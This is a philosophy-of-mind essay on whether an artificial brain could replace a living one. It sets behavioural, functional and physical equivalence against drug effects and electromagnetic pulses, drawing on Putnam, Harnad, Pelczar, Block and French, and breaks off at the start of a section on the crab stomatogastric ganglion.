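# Can an Artificial Neural Network Replace a Brain in Every Respect? Behaviour, Drugs and Electromagnetic Pulses

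## The question and the four kinds of artificial brain

An artificial brain, or *substitute*, is a system that replaces all or part of a living brain and does the same work. Nobody has built one for a whole human brain, but philosophers and roboticists have considered the idea since at least the 1970s because it makes more definite the old question of how much of a person depends on the brain's activity and how much on the material that carries it out.

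Suppose surgeons have replaced a woman's brain with electronics. She talks as she did before the operation, recognises her friends and returns to her job. But coffee, which used to keep her awake at night, no longer affects her. Then a nuclear weapon explodes high in the atmosphere and produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a short, strong burst of electromagnetic energy that can disrupt or destroy electronics. She collapses, but the people around her are unharmed.

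Her friends would probably have said that the replacement had succeeded, up to the day of the pulse. A pharmacologist would have had doubts from the first cup of coffee. One could reply that not responding to coffee is no more a mental loss than a change in the weight of her head, and that every physical thing can fail in some way. Living brains fail within minutes without oxygen, which electronics do not need. But the chemistry that caffeine acts on may also help keep a person awake, or help them feel anything at all. If so, her indifference to coffee is a clue to a loss that never showed in her conversation. Whether the replacement succeeded depends largely on the kind of substitute she has, and people who argue about artificial brains often have quite different kinds in mind.

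### Neurons and network units

The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, which are cells specialised for signalling. Each neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane by pumping ions, which are electrically charged atoms, in and out. When incoming signals push this voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush through, and the voltage jumps and falls back within a millisecond or so. This jump, called a spike, travels down the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other cells. One neuron may have thousands of synapses.

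At most synapses, the spike triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical such as glutamate or dopamine, which drifts across a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the other side. Receptors are proteins that change shape when a molecule of the right form attaches to them. Some are channels that let current flow at once. Others set off slower reactions inside the receiving cell, which can alter how readily it fires for seconds or much longer. A receptor reacts to any molecule that fits, whether a neighbouring neuron released it or the blood carried it in from the gut. Caffeine, for example, occupies receptors for adenosine, a substance that builds up during waking hours and damps the activity of neurons.

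A unit in an artificial neural network is a piece of arithmetic. It takes in numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

A common choice of *f* returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.8, and the constant is −1. The sum and the output are then both 0.3. If the middle input changes from 0 to 1, the sum drops to −0.7 and the output is zero, so the negative weight acts roughly like an inhibitory synapse. Without the nonlinear step, a stack of many layers could compute only what a single layer can. Training adjusts the weights by small amounts, very many times, until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

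Artificial neurons were deliberately modelled on biological ones. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, trace the line from the idealised neurons of McCulloch and Pitts in 1943 to language models with billions of parameters, and stress that the artificial unit is much simpler than the cell. The pyramidal neurons of the cortex have separate sets of branches for signals coming up from the senses and for signals coming back from other areas. Acetylcholine and dopamine adjust how whole populations of cells work. Farisco and colleagues note that large-scale brain models do represent such modulation, as a functional pattern. A program can use a number for the dopamine level to rescale other numbers, but the computer contains no dopamine and no receptor for a drug to block.

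### Functionalism and multiple realizability

Whether the missing chemistry matters to the mind depends on what a mental state is. According to functionalism, a state's causal role determines which mental state it is, whatever fills that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates the view with an admittedly simplistic account of pain. On this account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. A certain kind of neural activity may play this role in humans, but if something in an android's silicon played it, the android would be in pain too.

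Functionalism differs from behaviourism. For a logical behaviourist, to say that Henry has a toothache is to say that he is disposed to moan and rub his jaw. But a good actor can acquire that disposition without the pain, and a person with a strong enough motive can have the pain and suppress the moaning. Functionalists therefore include the states between stimulus and response. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam did this with a machine table, a list of rules of the form: if the system is in state *S*ᵢ and receives input *I*ⱼ, it goes into state *S*ₖ and produces output *O*ₗ. Two systems can produce the same outputs over a long run of inputs while passing through different states. So a functionalist of this kind would treat the woman's normal conversation as good evidence about her mind, but would also want to know what happens between her hearing a question and answering it.

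Multiple realizability is the claim that many different physical kinds can realise the same mental kind. Putnam used it in 1967 against the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain. If pain were identical with one physical-chemical kind, all of them would have to share that kind, as would any android or Martian that could possibly feel pain. It is very unlikely that they do, so pain is not identical with any one such kind.

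David Lewis answered in 1969 that an identity can hold within a domain. The winning lottery number can be 03 this week and 61 last week without contradiction, and pain may likewise be one thing in human nervous systems and another in those of molluscs. Later defenders of this reply cited temperature, which is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but something else in a plasma.

Putnam's argument is weaker support for the case of the woman with the electronic brain than it looks. The animals on the list differ considerably in anatomy, but they all have neurons, synapses and neurotransmitters. Only the androids and Martians have none of these, and they are imaginary. The living examples make it plausible that pain does not need a human brain, but the further claim that pain could occur without any neurochemistry needs a separate argument.

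### The imagined operation

The best-known attempt at such an argument is a story about surgery that gradually replaces a brain's neurons. The oldest version listed by the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* dates from 1980, but the roboticist Hans Moravec (1978) had already described one in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. In Moravec's version, a patient lies awake while a surgeon, probably a machine, examines a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface of the brain. The surgeon writes a program that simulates the clump, and runs fine wires to the clump so that the program receives the same inputs as the cells. Tiny relays around the clump let the patient switch between tissue and program by pressing a button. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the cells and moves on to the next clump.

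Moravec was describing a way to outlive the body. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used the same scenario to draw out what he took to be a consequence of an argument by the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle had argued that running a program is never enough to give a system intentionality, the capacity of thoughts and words to be about something, because intentionality depends on the particular causal powers of brains. In *The 'causal power' of machines*, a commentary published alongside Searle's article, Pylyshyn (1980) imagined integrated circuit chips replacing more and more of your brain cells, each with the same input-output function as the cell it replaces. If Searle is right, you would in all likelihood go on speaking exactly as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it."

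Pylyshyn found this astonishing and meant it as a reason to reject the view. Searle had compared intentionality to lactation, saying nobody is surprised that only certain materials can produce milk. Pylyshyn replied that milk is a substance defined by its physical and chemical properties, whereas nobody expects to test for thought by titrating brain tissue. He also challenged Searle to name the level that matters, such as cell assemblies, neurons, protein molecules or atoms. Whichever level Searle chose, Pylyshyn argued, someone could simulate it in what Searle called the wrong kind of stuff.

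Pylyshyn observed in the commentary that having the same causal powers is a stricter requirement than having the same function, so two systems can match in function and still differ in what they can cause and undergo. The woman and her former self are an example. Her chips pass on signals just as her cells did, but the caffeine in coffee affected only the cells. Whether the chips have the same "input-output function" as the cells depends on what counts as an input. If only signals from other neurons count, the chips match the cells perfectly. But if an input is anything that affects when a neuron fires, caffeine is an input, and chips that ignore it have the wrong function.

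Five years later, *Against Neural Chauvinism* (Cuda, 1985) discussed Searle's example of a device that reproduces the firing of every neuron in a brain. Searle objected that the device simulates the wrong things, because it copies the form of the firing sequence but not the brain's ability to produce intentional states. In Cuda's story, homunculi, very small people, take over the jobs of the neurons in the head of a man called Fred. Cuda was arguing against the claim that functional equivalence to a human being, even at the level of neuron firings, is insufficient for conscious states, which is a narrower aim than showing that functionalism is true. Anyone who holds that claim has to explain what happens to Fred as the homunculi take over, and Chalmers later built an argument about fading and "dancing" experiences on this requirement.

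Moravec's own later version, in *After Life* (Moravec 1989), describes the procedure in the most detail. The surgeon's hand, covered in microscopic instruments, rests on the exposed brain. Magnetic resonance measurements map the chemistry of the top few millimetres in three dimensions, and antennas pick up the pulses passing among the neurons. The surgeon uses these data and a general knowledge of neural architecture to write a program for the top layer, then compares its signals with the tissue's and adjusts it until they match almost perfectly. The patient again has a button, and while the patient holds it down, electrodes override the tissue and replace its signals with the program's output. The surgeon then cuts the layer away and moves the hand a little deeper. At the end the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the simulation wakes up in a new one. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*,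 quotes the doctrine behind this, that a person is the pattern and the process going on in head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly."

In both of Moravec's operations, the simulation is checked by comparing signals in an alert patient and asking whether anything feels different. The surgeon anaesthetises only the skull, and doesn't test the simulation under caffeine or a general anaesthetic before cutting away the tissue. A program fitted to a sober, wakeful brain could pass this check and still go wrong once the chemistry around it changed. Halfway through the operation, a drug would affect the deeper layers of tissue but not the simulated ones. The story shows at most that the patient would notice no difference under the conditions of the test.

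### Four candidates

In these discussions, "artificial brain" can refer to four kinds of system, and giving it coffee or exposing it to an electromagnetic pulse means something different for each.

**A language model** is a network trained on a very large amount of human text to produce similar text. It imitates what human brains produce without copying any of their parts. It can describe a sleepless night after too much espresso, or write like someone who is having one, because people have written about such nights, but it has nothing that corresponds to an adenosine receptor. Language models are in everyday use and are already comparable to people in much of their verbal behaviour, though none is a copy of a particular person.

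**A software emulation at the level of neurons** starts from one particular brain. The plan that Shores discusses comes from a 2008 "roadmap" by Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg. It involves scanning the brain in fine detail, recording its components and their connections, and running a program that updates the state of every component from moment to moment. They hypothesise that this requires only a complete database of low-level facts and the local rules of change, not an understanding of the whole system. The higher-level activity should then follow, as a swarm forms from the movements of single gnats. Bostrom and Sandberg distinguish an emulation, which reproduces all the relevant properties of the original, from a simulation, which reproduces only some. Whether a model counts as an emulation therefore depends on which properties are relevant. A model with every spike and every connection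 strength but no adenosine receptors is complete on one list of relevant properties and badly incomplete on another. Models of this kind exist for small animals, including one of the fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons, based on its wiring diagram, but nothing comparable exists for a human brain.

**Hardware units that replace neurons one by one inside a living body** are the kind Pylyshyn had in mind and the kind the woman in the example has. Chalmers describes the engineering in the most detail. Each chip has tiny transducers that convert electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal. The chip processes this signal, and other devices convert the result back into electrical and chemical outputs. Once two neighbouring neurons are both chips, an ordinary digital link replaces the transducers between them. As the replaced region grows, biochemistry remains only along its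 edge, and when replacement is complete it plays no essential part. Coffee would presumably affect the patient in the early stages, through the remaining tissue, and less and less after that, unless the designers made the chips sensitive to caffeine. Experimenters have wired single electronic neurons, and small groups of them, into living circuits, but no one has replaced a region of a human brain cell by cell.

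**A simulation at the level of molecules** would model receptors, channels, ions and neurotransmitters directly. A programmer could add simulated caffeine, and if the chemistry were right, it would bind to the simulated adenosine receptors and change the firing without a rule written for caffeine. A simulated electromagnetic pulse would not harm the simulated tissue, just as a real pulse does not harm a person. A real pulse could still wreck the computer, and real coffee would not affect the model unless a sensor supplied data about it. Of the candidates, this is the furthest from being built. Simulations that track every atom are limited to single proteins and small patches of membrane, mostly for far less than a second of simulated time, and a whole neuron is far too large for them.

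Success is hardest to judge for the hardware units. The coffee hardly matters for a language model, because anyone who doubts that it could replace a brain can point to many larger differences. A molecular simulation, if anyone could run one, would respond correctly to simulated caffeine, and the remaining dispute would be about the machine it runs on. A neuron-level emulation lacks the chemistry, but as long as it runs on a computer in a laboratory, its defenders can say that no coffee has ever reached it. That defence is not available for the woman with the hardware units, because her bloodstream carries caffeine to where her receptors used to be. Her chips are assumed to reproduce the signalling of her cells exactly, so bad wiring cannot explain why she sleeps after drinking coffee. Whether the replacement has failed depends on what her surgeons promised to keep the same.

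## Behavioural, functional and physical equivalence

Her surgeons might have promised behavioural equivalence, meaning that she would behave as she always had. They might instead have promised functional equivalence, where every new part does the job of the part it replaced, or physical equivalence, where the new brain is made of the same materials as the old one, in the same arrangement. Each promise is vague until someone specifies which conditions it covers and how close the match must be.

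### What each promise leaves open

*Behavioural equivalence* means giving the same outputs for the same inputs. To state it exactly, one first has to choose an interface, the boundary at which inputs count as entering the system and outputs as leaving it. One then chooses a set *I* of input sequences, a measure *d* of how far apart two outputs are, a tolerance *ε* and a duration *T*. Systems A and B are behaviourally equivalent, relative to these choices, if for every sequence in *I* and every moment up to *T*:

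*d*(output of A, output of B) ≤ *ε*

Each choice can change whether the woman counts as matching her former self. She matches if the test consists of ordinary questions and answers in writing over one afternoon. She no longer matches if the test runs until morning, with coffee added to the inputs and the time she falls asleep added to the outputs. The tolerance cannot be zero, because a living brain does not repeat itself exactly. Even before the operation, she would have worded her answers differently if asked the same question on two mornings. It therefore makes more sense to compare ranges of likely outputs, and to pass the substitute if its answers fall among those the original might have given.

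*Functional equivalence* also requires a match between the systems' internal workings. Systems A and B are functionally equivalent if their parts can be paired so that whenever one part of A affects another, their counterparts in B interact in the corresponding way. What counts as a part depends on the level of detail, or grain, of the comparison. At the level of neurons, the parts are cells, and the causal relations are which cells make which others fire, and when. At the level of molecules, receptors and ion channels are parts too, and a chip that matches a neuron perfectly from outside may contain nothing to pair them with. Philosophers disagree about which grain a mind requires. The pairing also holds only over some range of conditions, since two parts might exchange the right signals at normal body temperature but the wrong ones during a fever.

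Two systems have *physical equivalence* if they are made of the same materials in the same arrangement, and so respond alike to every physical influence. Even this definition must allow small differences, because no copy would have every molecule in the same position, and the molecules in the woman's own brain were always moving.

Physical equivalence implies functional equivalence at every level of detail. Functional equivalence implies behavioural equivalence, as long as the matched parts include those that handle input and output, and small errors do not add up. Accumulating errors are a serious concern in a brain, because a chip that fires slightly late passes the delay on to thousands of others.

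Functional equivalence does not guarantee physical equivalence, and behavioural equivalence does not guarantee functional equivalence. Suppose an engineer builds the same adding circuit twice, once from transistors and once from reed relays, which are switches that close in a magnetic field. Each switch in one circuit has a counterpart in the other, and both circuits add correctly. Near a strong magnet, the relays stick shut and their circuit gives wrong answers, while the transistor circuit still works. The two circuits are functionally equivalent at the level of switches, but not physically equivalent. Harnad (1994), in *Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?*, gives an example of behavioural equivalence without functional equivalence. He describes an aeroplane that flies by means of internal magnets, which pull and push on distant objects. It can do everything an ordinary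 airliner can, but its internal workings are different.

### Two lamps that no test can tell apart

The mathematician Edward F. Moore formally defined behavioural equivalence in a 1956 paper on sequential machines. A sequential machine has a finite number of states and follows a table of rules like Putnam's, except that its output depends only on its current state. Two machines are equivalent if no sequence of inputs, however long, makes their outputs differ. The definition needs no tolerance, because the outputs are separate symbols that either match or don't.

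Take two lamps, each with one button. Lamp A has a switch with two positions. Lamp B has a wheel with four.

| Lamp | State | Light | Next state without a press | Next state after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Off | dark | Off | On |
| A | On | lit | On | Off |
| B | 0 | dark | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | lit | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | dark | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | lit | 3 | 0 |

Suppose lamp A starts at Off and lamp B at 0. We can pair Off with both 0 and 2, and On with both 1 and 3. In each pair, the lamps are either both lit or both unlit. A press moves the lamps from one such pair to another, and without a press they stay where they are. The lamps therefore always match in light, although their internal states don't correspond one to one. If grit stops the wheel from leaving position 3, lamp B will work for two presses, light up on the third and stay lit. Lamp A has no position 3, so it can't fail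 in quite that way. A drug acts on a brain more like grit than like a press of the button.

Someone who only pressed the button would have no reason to think that lamp B had four states. In *A Formal Analysis of the Concept of Behavioral Individuation of Mental States*, Malicki (2021) proves that every Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) is behaviourally equivalent to one whose internal states an observer could all tell apart by behaviour alone. The procedure in the proof is to find two states with the same possible futures, redirect the transitions that lead to one of them to the other, and delete a state once nothing leads to it. Applied to lamp B, this procedure merges state 2 into 0 and state 3 into 1, which leaves lamp A.

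Malicki thinks this is a problem for Putnam's machine-table functionalism. If some table of states describes a person's mind, a reduced table accounts for the same behaviour, and without an independent theory of mind we have no reason to prefer the original. That is true for observers limited to the interface. But an anatomist can open lamp B and count the wheel's positions, and even someone who never opened it could learn about them by watching how the lamp fails.

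Moore also proved that testing from outside has a limit. For any machine and any experiment on it, there are other machines that would give the same results in that experiment but different results in some further one. A lamp might work like lamp A for a million presses and then go dark. If two machines are known to have *n* and *m* states, however, any difference between them shows up in some sequence of fewer than *n* + *m* inputs. Trying all 32 sequences of five inputs is therefore enough to show whether the two lamps behave identically. A human brain, even if each of its neurons could only be firing or silent, would have 2 to the power of 86 billion states, too many for the bound to help. Moravec's patient, pressing a button on the operating table, tests almost none of the possible sequences.

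### Harnad's levels

The best-known ranking of these requirements starts from Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Minds, Machines and Turing* (Harnad, 2001) treats this test as one level in a series. "Toy" models, which reproduce only a fragment of what people can do, such as playing chess, are below it. At the levels above it, the machine has to match a person in progressively more respects. Harnad sets the duration at a lifetime for every level, because fooling most of the judges on one evening does not show a lasting capacity.

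| Level | What must match | Coffee | Electromagnetic pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | Written conversation | Must discuss it as a person would | The letters must not stop |
| T3 | Everything the body outwardly does | Must lie awake after it | Must stay on its feet |
| T4 | Internal workings as well | Counterparts of the receptors must react | Synthetic parts may still fail |
| T5 | Every physical respect | Same response | Same response |

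The entries for coffee and the pulse apply Harnad's definitions to the woman's case. T2 and T3 require behavioural equivalence at different interfaces, T4 requires functional equivalence in very fine detail, and T5 requires physical equivalence. Harnad moves from T2 to T3 partly because real pen pals enclose things with their letters. A pen pal who could never comment on a photograph would eventually arouse suspicion, and seeing a photograph takes more than handling words.

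Drug responses belong to brain chemistry, which T4 covers, but they can also show in outward behaviour. Coffee can keep a person up half the night, and people drink it in the course of an ordinary lifetime, so strictly speaking the woman already fails T3. Someone who had lived with her for years might well notice, without knowing anything about receptors.

Harnad's borderline cases show how hard it is to say where T3 ends. Facial expression clearly belongs to T3, and blushing, heart rate and the widening of the pupils that supposedly happens when we find someone attractive arguably do too. The later cases depend on what is inside the body. A kick to the left side of the head can leave a person speechless where a kick to the right side does not. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain's electrical activity. People bleed when cut, and a surgeon who opens the skull finds grey and white matter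 and neuropeptides, a class of signalling molecules, where a robot would have silicon chips. An observer could in principle detect all of these differences, but they mostly require different equipment. A blush is visible to the naked eye, a heartbeat may require a stethoscope, and neuropeptides require a laboratory. The line between T3 and T4 therefore depends on what the testers may use and what they may do to the candidate. The kick is the case most like a drug, because it acts on the brain without passing through the senses and its effect shows in speech.

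T4 is similarly loose. In 1994 Harnad described it as indistinguishability at the level of neurons and molecules. The later version allows synthetic materials, as long as surgeons could swap parts of any size between the copy and a living person. Suppose they move a synthetic adenosine receptor from the copy into someone's brain. If it responds correctly to adenosine, it will work under ordinary conditions, but it might not respond to caffeine as the natural receptor does. The swap would then succeed only in a person who avoids caffeine, so "swappable" also needs specified conditions. T4's definition also allows a synthetic part that does everything its natural counterpart does until a strong electromagnetic pulse burns it out.

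Harnad thinks T3 is the right level for deciding whether to credit a candidate with a mind, though he allows that some details of the brain may turn out to be essential. His difficulty with T4 is that nobody knows how to find out which details those are.

### The surface of a brain

T2 and T3 both put the interface at the outside of a whole person. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* draws it around the brain alone. The input surface is the part of the brain that the body directly influences (the sensory neurons), and the output surface is the part that directly influences the body (the motor neurons). Pelczar calls the two together the brain's operational surface. Everything between them is internal wiring.

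Pelczar notes that, strictly speaking, the outside world acts directly on every cell of the brain, since even Pluto's gravity does. He excludes such influences by counting only those that depend on the affected part belonging to a brain. Pluto's gravity is easy to dismiss because it doesn't affect anyone's thinking, but caffeine, which also reaches cells throughout the brain without passing through the sensory neurons, affects thinking considerably.

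The choice of surface can matter even without drugs. In one of Pelczar's cases, adapted from David Lewis, surgeons disconnect the brain of Joe, a sane man, from his body and reconnect the nerves differently, so that the body behaves as if its owner were insane. Joe has changed if we compare bodies, but his brain would still send the same outgoing signals in response to the same incoming ones.

With this surface in place, Pelczar sorts views of the mind from the most permissive to the most demanding:

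- For a behaviourist, the right bodily dispositions are enough, whatever produces them. Pelczar puts Blake Lemoine here, the Google engineer who in 2022 took the company's LaMDA chatbot to be sentient on the strength of talking to it.
- For an input-output functionalist, a brain's input-output properties fix its mental properties, and the wiring behind them is irrelevant.
- For a mainstream functionalist, the wiring matters too. Two systems must share their detailed organisation, roughly neuron by neuron, before one can infer that they have the same mind.
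- For an "organicist", only a living organism can have a mind like ours. This is a biological view, but it asks for less than physical equivalence, because an animal could qualify without matching any human brain molecule for molecule.

Blockhead, a creature with a lookup table for a brain, is the standard case for separating the two kinds of functionalist. It comes from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), in which the philosopher Ned Block argues for what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could be exactly alike in all their actual and potential behaviour and still differ in how they produce it.

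In Pelczar's version, surgeons take out your brain and connect your body by radio to a computer running an enormous Excel workbook. At each moment the computer translates the signals from your sense organs into a string of characters and looks that string up in the first column of the open spreadsheet. The second column contains a string that controls your muscles, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. Changing sheets lets the response depend on everything that has happened since the start. With only one sheet, the same stimulus would always produce the same response, so the creature could never learn. The entries are chosen so that your body behaves in every situation exactly as it would have with your own brain.

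No one could build Blockhead. If its senses could be in only 100 different states at each step, 40 steps would require 100⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰, sheets, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. The case matters as a test of principle. Mainstream functionalists hold that Blockhead has no mind, while input-output functionalists hold that its mind is just like yours.

Pelczar takes the second side. His argument for this view of thinking is evolutionary, and is separate from his case for conscious experience. Natural selection shaped brains mainly for the behaviour they produce, and internal wiring affected survival mainly through that behaviour. If thinking is what selection shaped brains to do, then thinking consists in having the right input-output properties. A mainstream functionalist can accept all the biology but reject that condition, replying that selection shaped brains to produce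 useful behaviour and that thinking is how they produce it.

Much of the dispute is therefore about whether anything in Blockhead's design disqualifies it. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that someone wrote every response in the table in advance, so Blockhead's earlier states do not shape its later ones as a person's earlier thoughts do. Pelczar answers that which sheet is open now does depend on which sheets were open before. He adds that you would still have beliefs if a demon had written down every possible state of your brain before you were born and now consulted its notebook to move your brain from each state to the next. Another objection, which draws on the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, is that intelligence consists in avoiding hopelessly large searches. Pelczar replies that mammals still count as regulating their temperature, even though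 they use far more energy than reptiles to do it. The reply about efficiency is persuasive, but the demon example is less so, since many people will feel that the demon is doing the thinking.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, raises a different objection to the example. It argues that the character of the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, regardless of its internal processing. A behaviourist who accepted this could agree that Block's machine is unintelligent without looking inside it.

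A table of responses to the senses, such as Blockhead's workbook, can match a drug's effects only where the senses detect the drug. The workbook receives only signals from the body, and caffeine cannot reach it. The workbook's author could still have written the sheets so that the taste of coffee in the evening leads to a restless night. But decaffeinated coffee that tasted the same would then also keep Blockhead awake, unless some other signal from the body distinguished the two.

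The woman's chips raise a different problem for the input-output view. Pelczar defines a brain's dispositions at a given time by the conditional probability that its output surface will be in a certain state at the next moment, given the present state of its input surface and given that the brain survives. Caffeine changes these probabilities in a living brain, so the same quiet bedroom no longer leads to sleep. The chips and the old brain therefore have the same input-output properties before the coffee but different ones an hour later. If a pulse destroys the chips, the definition does not cover that case, because it assumes the brain survives, so two brains could share all these properties even though a pulse would burn out only one of them.

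### What a conversation can reveal

In Harnad's ranking, a written conversation reveals much less about a candidate than meeting it in person would. The psychologist Robert French disagrees, arguing in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000) that typed questions can reveal differences in the body as well as the mind, and that only something with a human body and a human life could pass even the ordinary Turing test. He thinks this makes it a poor test of intelligence in general, since an intelligent being with its eyes on its knees would fail.

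French's method uses what he calls subcognitive questions, which draw on associations that people build up without noticing. For example, how good is "Flugly" as a name for a glamorous film star, or for a teddy bear, and how good are dry leaves as a hiding place? The interrogator first puts a long list of such questions to a sample of people and records the spread of their answers. She then puts the same list to both candidates and identifies as the human the one whose answers more closely match the sample's.

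Other questions involve small experiments on the body. One asks the subject to press their palms together, fold down both middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and try to separate the other pairs of fingertips one at a time. The ring fingers will not separate. Someone with hands discovers this in seconds, but a machine without them would need a detailed theory of the hand's muscles. French also asks whether a mouthful of cola feels more like a slap, cold soup or a foot waking up after going to sleep, and reports that everyone he asked chose the foot. Another of his proposals is to flash letters on the screen in the human eye's blind spot.

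The questions about associations are now a somewhat weaker test, because a language model learns many of these associations from human writing. It can even learn the trick with the ring fingers if enough people have described it. French assumed that a machine without human experience would need explicit programming to answer such questions, and rightly thought it absurd to program in every answer. The experiments on the body are still a better test, provided that the interrogator keeps inventing new ones.

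Questions about being drunk show the limits of this method. A machine that had never read about drinking would struggle with "Is being drunk more like stepping off a roundabout or waking from a nap?", but people have written about drinking at length, so a machine could learn about it by reading. The woman could answer easily because she was drunk a few times before her operation and, by assumption, her chips preserve her memories. Such questions test what a candidate knows about alcohol, and it can know a great deal without being able to get drunk.

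An interrogator who follows French more closely would ask for an experiment in which each candidate drinks three glasses of wine, waits half an hour, then counts down from 100 in sevens as fast as it can. A human candidate who obeys will slow down and make mistakes. A machine with a good enough model of drunkenness could produce the same delays and mistakes, since it knows from the instruction what state to imitate. To prevent this, the interrogator would have to send both candidates unmarked drinks, some alcoholic and some not, with the taste of alcohol disguised. A candidate's typing could then show which drinks had contained alcohol, but only if alcohol affects that candidate. The interrogator would still read the results as text, but the drinks would have to be delivered physically.

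## Why a drug or a pulse differs from an ordinary stimulus

An alcoholic drink affects a human candidate's brain in two ways. It stimulates taste receptors in the mouth, and nerves carry the resulting signals to the brain. Its alcohol also passes from the gut into the blood and then into the brain, where it changes how neurons respond to incoming signals. If the interface lies at the sensory neurons, where Pelczar puts it, only the taste is an input. The alcohol is an *intervention*, an influence that changes a system's internal workings without passing through its interface.

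An electromagnetic pulse is also an intervention. It acts directly on the chips in the woman's electronic brain, so she would collapse when the weapon exploded even if she saw and heard nothing unusual. A shouted warning would reach the same chips through her ears, and they would process it as her neurons would have.

### Inputs and parameters

Engineers often describe a system that changes over time with a pair of equations:

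*dx*/*dt* = *f*(*x*, *u*; *θ*)

*y* = *g*(*x*)

Here *u* is the input, such as the signals arriving from the eyes, and *y* is the output, such as the signals sent to the muscles. The internal state *x* might be the voltage of every neuron at a given moment. *f* gives the rate at which the state changes, and *g* gives the output for each state. The parameters *θ* are quantities that *f* depends on but stay roughly constant while the system works, such as the strength of each synapse or the number of channels of each type in a membrane. A sight or a sound changes *u*, whereas a drug changes *θ*, as do heat, acidity and injury.

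Suppose the surgeons try many inputs and find that the woman's old brain and her new chips always give the same output. They have compared the two systems with each at only one setting of its parameters. Caffeine at a concentration *c* in her blood would have changed the old brain's parameters, but it doesn't change the chips' parameters. The earlier tests put no limit on how much the outputs may now differ, because the drug's effect could be to add a term *c* × *h*(*x*, *u*) to *f*, where *h* is any function. Without the drug, *c* is zero and so is this term, so no drug-free test, however long, gives any information about *h*.

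### Three systems that multiply by six

Three simple systems each multiply a number *u* by 6 to give an output *y*. System A has two internal routes, one multiplying by 4 and the other by 2, and adds the results, so *y* = (4 + 2)*u*. System B also adds the results of two routes, but they multiply by 1 and 5, so *y* = (1 + 5)*u*. The third system, a chip, multiplies by 6 in one step. Given an input of 10, all three return 60.

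(To fit the two equations above, let *dx*/*dt* = −*x* + (*a* + *b*)*u* and *y* = *x*. For a steady input, *x* settles at (*a* + *b*)*u*, where the rate of change is zero. The parameters *θ* are then the pair *a* and *b*.)

If all three systems receive a drug that halves the first component, system A returns (2 + 2)*u*, system B returns (0.5 + 5)*u*, and the chip, which has no such component, gives the same output as before. The table also includes other interventions, such as a pulse assumed to destroy the chip and leave the rest intact.

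| Condition | System A | System B | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 6*u* | 6*u* | 6*u* |
| Drug that halves the first component | 4*u* | 5.5*u* | 6*u* |
| Drug that halves the second component | 5*u* | 3.5*u* | 6*u* |
| Drug that halves both components | 3*u* | 3*u* | 6*u* |
| Pulse that destroys electronics | 6*u* | 6*u* | 0 |

An intervention reveals a difference between two systems only when it acts unequally on the parts that differ. A drug that halves both components therefore cannot distinguish A from B. One drug impairs A more than B, and another impairs B more than A, so neither system is more robust overall.

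Interventions can also serve as measurements. Drug-free tests show that *a* + *b* = 6, but infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy that equation. The drug halves the first component, so testing system A after a dose gives a second equation, *a*/2 + *b* = 4. Only *a* = 4 and *b* = 2 satisfy both.

The three systems are equivalent only if the drug is left off the list of inputs. To include it, let *c* run from 0 for no drug to 1 for the full dose, and treat it as a second input alongside *u*. The outputs are then (6 − 2*c*)*u* for system A, (6 − 0.5*c*)*u* for system B, and 6*u* for the chip. The original tests established only that these agree when *c* is 0. At every other dose they disagree, except in the trivial case where *u* is 0. Over the larger set of inputs, then, the three were not equivalent even before anyone gave the drug. Whether they match also depends on the permitted error.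 If *u* is 1 and the permitted error is 0.5, system B and the chip match at every dose, while system A and the chip stop matching once *c* passes 0.25.

An engineer could fit the chip with a sensor for the drug and a rule that subtracts 2*cu*. That rule would be right for a chip replacing system A, but a chip replacing system B would need to subtract 0.5*cu*. The engineer could not work out which rule to use from measurements made without the drug, and the woman's surgeons would have had the same difficulty with coffee.

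### The rhythm of a crab's stomach

Living circuits can resemble systems A and B, and the best-studied examples come from crabs. The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 26 to 30 neurons, drives the muscles of the crab's stomach. Experimenters can remove it, pin it in a dish of saline, and record from it for hours while changing the temperature or the chemistry. It keeps producing the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order about once a second. In the animal, this rhythm drives the muscles that filter food.

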